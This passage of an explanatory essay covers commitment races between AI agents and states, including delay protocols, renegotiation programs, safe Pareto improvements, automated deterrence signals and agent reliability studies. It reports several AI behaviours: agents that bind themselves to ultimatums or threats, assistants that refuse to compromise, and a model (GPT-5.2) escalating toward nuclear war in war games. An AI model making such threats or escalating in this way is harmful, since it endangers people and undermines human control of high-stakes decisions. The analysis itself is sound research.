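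### A delay before commitments bind

One proposed remedy for blind collisions is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. The Boomerang protocol would do this through a shared registry, which might run on a blockchain or belong to an international body. The name refers to a driver who commits by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but the wheel flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

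Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken and the provisional period lasts a minute. It works as follows:

1. Alice registers a commitment to drive straight on. A second later Bob does the same, before he has seen hers.
2. The registry publishes both commitments with the times at which they arrived. Neither driver can shorten the minute.
3. Before the minute is up, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel the commitment. Bob's decision may depend on Alice's because he registered later, but hers may not depend on his.
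4. Bob's decision is "cancel if Alice keeps hers", and Alice's is "keep". When they open the decisions, the registry cancels Bob's commitment and makes Alice's binding.

With the earlier payoffs for Chicken, Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1, whereas both would have got 0 in a crash. The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise each driver would hurry to show the other that they would keep their commitment. To discourage leaks, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment.

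The delay also leaves time to find a better arrangement. If both swerve, each gets 3, so Bob could offer to pay Alice 1.5 to swerve as well. She would then have 4.5 and he would have 1.5, which is better for both. An extra rule lets Alice base her decision on whether Bob goes through with the offer.

In real disputes, the parties may not realise at first that their commitments clash. Two states that have each promised to defend 55 of 100 units of land could use the delay to discover the overlap and redraw the border.

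If the side that registers second always cancels, the chance of conflict in the illustration falls from 85% to 20%, the same as when the sides commit in turn. If it cancels only half the time, the chance is 52%. Bob might refuse to cancel because he hopes Alice will lose her nerve, or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness that will help him in later disputes.

The protocol makes a hasty start less dangerous, but it doesn't end the race. The driver who registers first still gets the better outcome, so both have a reason to register quickly. It would also need to become the most convenient and credible way to make commitments, because a state that wanted to avoid the delay could bind itself in another way. It would probably be very hard to persuade a government with its own missiles and control system to use the protocol.

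### Making a clash less costly

The parties could agree to replace clashes with a less damaging outcome, rather than try to make clashes rarer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how computer programs that can read each other's code might do this.

In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. One time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and the last is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This could happen if each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way to a program that won't compromise.

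A *renegotiation program* starts with an ordinary program of this kind, called its default, and adds a procedure for dealing with a clash:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do when they met.
3. It looks up a replacement for that result. For example, it might choose the last slot whenever the defaults would pick different ones.
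4. If both programs name the same replacement, they carry it out. If they don't, they do what their defaults would have done.

If Bob's program softened its demand to prevent a clash, Alice would have a reason to ask for more. Renegotiation avoids this because Bob's default keeps its full demand, and the replacement depends on what the two defaults would do. If Alice's program made a larger demand just because Bob's could renegotiate, it would no longer qualify for the replacement.

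DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, each player does at least as well by adding a suitable renegotiation procedure to its program. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a program just for being able to renegotiate. The players must also be able to read each other's code precisely, which Leskelä doubted would be possible for systems produced by large-scale training.

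They also show that a player can safely accept any replacement that gives them at least the lowest payoff they get across all efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each person, which is what the last slot provides. But when two states divide $100, one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side, so the guarantee is $0. That doesn't help a state that could expect $30 from a war.

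The states might still agree on something better than the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest replacing a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning. In Fearon's original example, each state would then expect $50 instead of $30.

#### Why a softer crash can backfire

If a clash does less damage, the parties may take more risks. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in six, so they crash about 3% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.7.

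If padding on the cars reduces the loss in a crash from 9 to 2, each driver goes straight 40% of the time, and they crash 16% of the time. Each can then expect only 2.2, so the padding has made both of them worse off.

A renegotiation program might cause a similar problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare a program with the same program plus renegotiation. But a player who knows that a clash will do less harm might choose a more aggressive program to begin with.

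A *safe Pareto improvement* makes no outcome worse for anyone and at least one outcome better, however the parties would have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the problem with the padding by improving the other outcomes as well, so that the drivers' incentives keep the same structure. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

| Drivers' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
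| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

This halves every difference between a driver's options, so the relative appeal of going straight and swerving doesn't change. Each driver should still go straight one time in six, and can now expect a payoff of about 3.8 instead of 2.7.

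The drivers also don't need to agree on who would have won. If each is sure that the other will swerve, each expects 5. Neither would accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, because that would be worth only 3 on average. But both can accept the new game, in which a driver who turns out to be right still gets 5.

The drivers need a way to produce the extra payoffs, so in this version the second driver can also "concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second driver, who would not normally concede. But the drivers can agree in advance to write their choices on paper, reveal them together and let the result determine what they do. If the first has written "straight" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives back 3. If both have written "straight", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise,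 which is worth −2 on average. They now crash only about 1.2% of the time.

All this requires a joint, binding agreement before the game begins, so it is too late for two governments that have already locked in separate ultimatums. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if an outside party would buy a contract whose value depended on the game's result, safe Pareto improvements would exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. It is hard to imagine anyone buying such a contract when the result might be a nuclear war.

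#### Punishment in proportion to the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, also proposes a way to limit the damage. If two agents dividing a pie have each committed to taking 51% without looking at the other's commitment, each destroys anything the other takes above 49%. Each also destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of 2 points leads to the loss of 6 points of the pie.

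The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent facing a rival that wanted 51% could claim 70% and still be sure of 49%, so it would lose nothing by overclaiming.

But the rule works best for agents that already nearly agree, because larger overlaps do much more damage. If both agents claim 60%, each gets 20%, and if both claim two-thirds, they destroy the whole pie.

The post originally argued that there is little time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at its rival. On 13 April, the author was less sure that an agent could avoid accidentally imagining its rival in enough detail to be influenced by it, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. A more serious flaw emerged three days later. An agent might sensibly make an exception for any rival that had committed to an ultimatum before the rival could have known about the exception.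 Yielding to such a rival avoids a fight and doesn't encourage more ultimatums, since the exception couldn't have influenced the rival's decision. But if agents make this exception, they again benefit from committing early and in ignorance, and the race may return.

### What the cures leave

These proposals deal mainly with collisions between two commitments:

| Harm | Delay before commitments bind | Agreed replacement for a clash |
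|---|---|---|
| Incompatible demands made blindly | Less likely, if the later party cancels | Less costly, if both have agreed to it |
| A demand that the target refuses | More time to reconsider | Less costly, if both have agreed to it |
| False alarms after commitments bind | No help | Some help, if it also applies to mistakes |
| Commitments that outlive their purpose | No help | Little help unless the terms allow for changes |
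| Threats that succeed | No help | Little or no help |

The delay even helps a party that registers a greedy demand first, because it gives the other side a safe way to yield. The safe Pareto improvement for Chicken raises the yielding driver's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves the other driver's at 5. This makes it acceptable to both, but also means that a successful bully loses nothing.

Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the commitments themselves by keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, restricting where people can deploy AI agents, and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. They also favour ways of building trust that are harder to use for threats. For instance, a unique identifier would let an agent build a reputation for keeping its word. The agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses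 from carrying them out and escape punishment.

### Automating the signal instead of the response

The best case for automation may be a system that only signals a state's resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state commit in advance to how it will reveal its resolve, while leaving its leaders free to fight or back down. A law or an algorithm would translate that resolve into a visible and costly action, such as a military exercise.

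Suppose a state holds an island and a challenger doesn't know whether the state would fight to keep it. A state with low resolve values the island at 80 but would give it up rather than fight. If challengers were sure the state would fight, 40% of them would stay away, so pretending to be determined would be worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 to a state with low resolve. A determined state therefore has to spend at least 32 on exercises to show that it isn't bluffing.

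An algorithm that the state could not override would make this expense unnecessary. If it held an exercise only when the state was determined, challengers could trust even an exercise that cost only 10. If the state is usually determined, the algorithm can reduce the average cost further by holding an exercise only when resolve is low, so that challengers take the absence of one as a sign of determination. When the state is determined 90% of the time, signalling costs an average of 28.8 without the algorithm, 9 if the algorithm signals determination with an exercise, and 1 if it signals low resolve with one.

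In the model, the algorithm doesn't change the chance of war. Tying one's hands, the more familiar strategy, leads to war at least as often. It can trap a state with low resolve into fighting. If the penalty for backing down is too small to trap the state, tying its hands may instead encourage bluffs that challengers decide to test. Sawada and colleagues find that a state still does better by tying its hands if it can create a large enough penalty, but they doubt that many states can.

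This kind of automation avoids several of the harms above. The algorithm makes no demand that could conflict with anyone else's or be used for extortion. A false alarm would waste fuel and ammunition without directly starting a war, although a frightened rival might mistake the exercise for preparation to attack.

The algorithm would still need information about the government's resolve, which the government itself might not know until a crisis came. It would also have to resist tampering. A government with low resolve would gain 22 by overriding the ordinary signal and holding a cheap exercise. Under the reversed scheme, it would gain 42 by cancelling the exercise that would reveal its low resolve. Sawada and colleagues leave for future work the case of a government that can sometimes interfere.

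The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz have been cited as evidence that people see automated systems as commitments, but the members of parliament surveyed did not find the automated threat more credible.

### Whether today's AI agents can keep a commitment

An agent that binds a government to its commitments has to behave the same way every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on the same customer-service and general-assistant tasks. The models' accuracy improved much more than their reliability did. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and rewording the instructions could change the result.

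The newest models broke their rules much less often, and their stated confidence predicted their accuracy better. Most models also handled technical faults well. But larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Models were right in about 90% of runs when they took similar steps each time, compared with 61% when their steps varied a lot.

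Good behaviour in one setting may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. A rival that had studied it only in games without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate when there was one.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent can't keep because of how its developers have deployed it. For instance, an ultimatum that expires on the first of the month would be empty if the agent's session ended the day before, because the agent would no longer be running when the time came to act.

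Unreliability can make a threat more or less dangerous. If attempts to commit were binding only half the time, two sides making blind demands in the earlier illustration would fight in 35% of cases instead of 85%. But an unreliable agent may also strike when it shouldn't, which is the same as a false alarm. Tests on customer-service tasks can't show which kind of failure would be more common in a system that controlled missiles.

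A government could avoid much of this uncertainty by having a short, fixed program control the trigger and using a language model only for advice. A rival could inspect and believe such a program more easily, but like Leskelä's other simple devices, it would handle unexpected situations badly.
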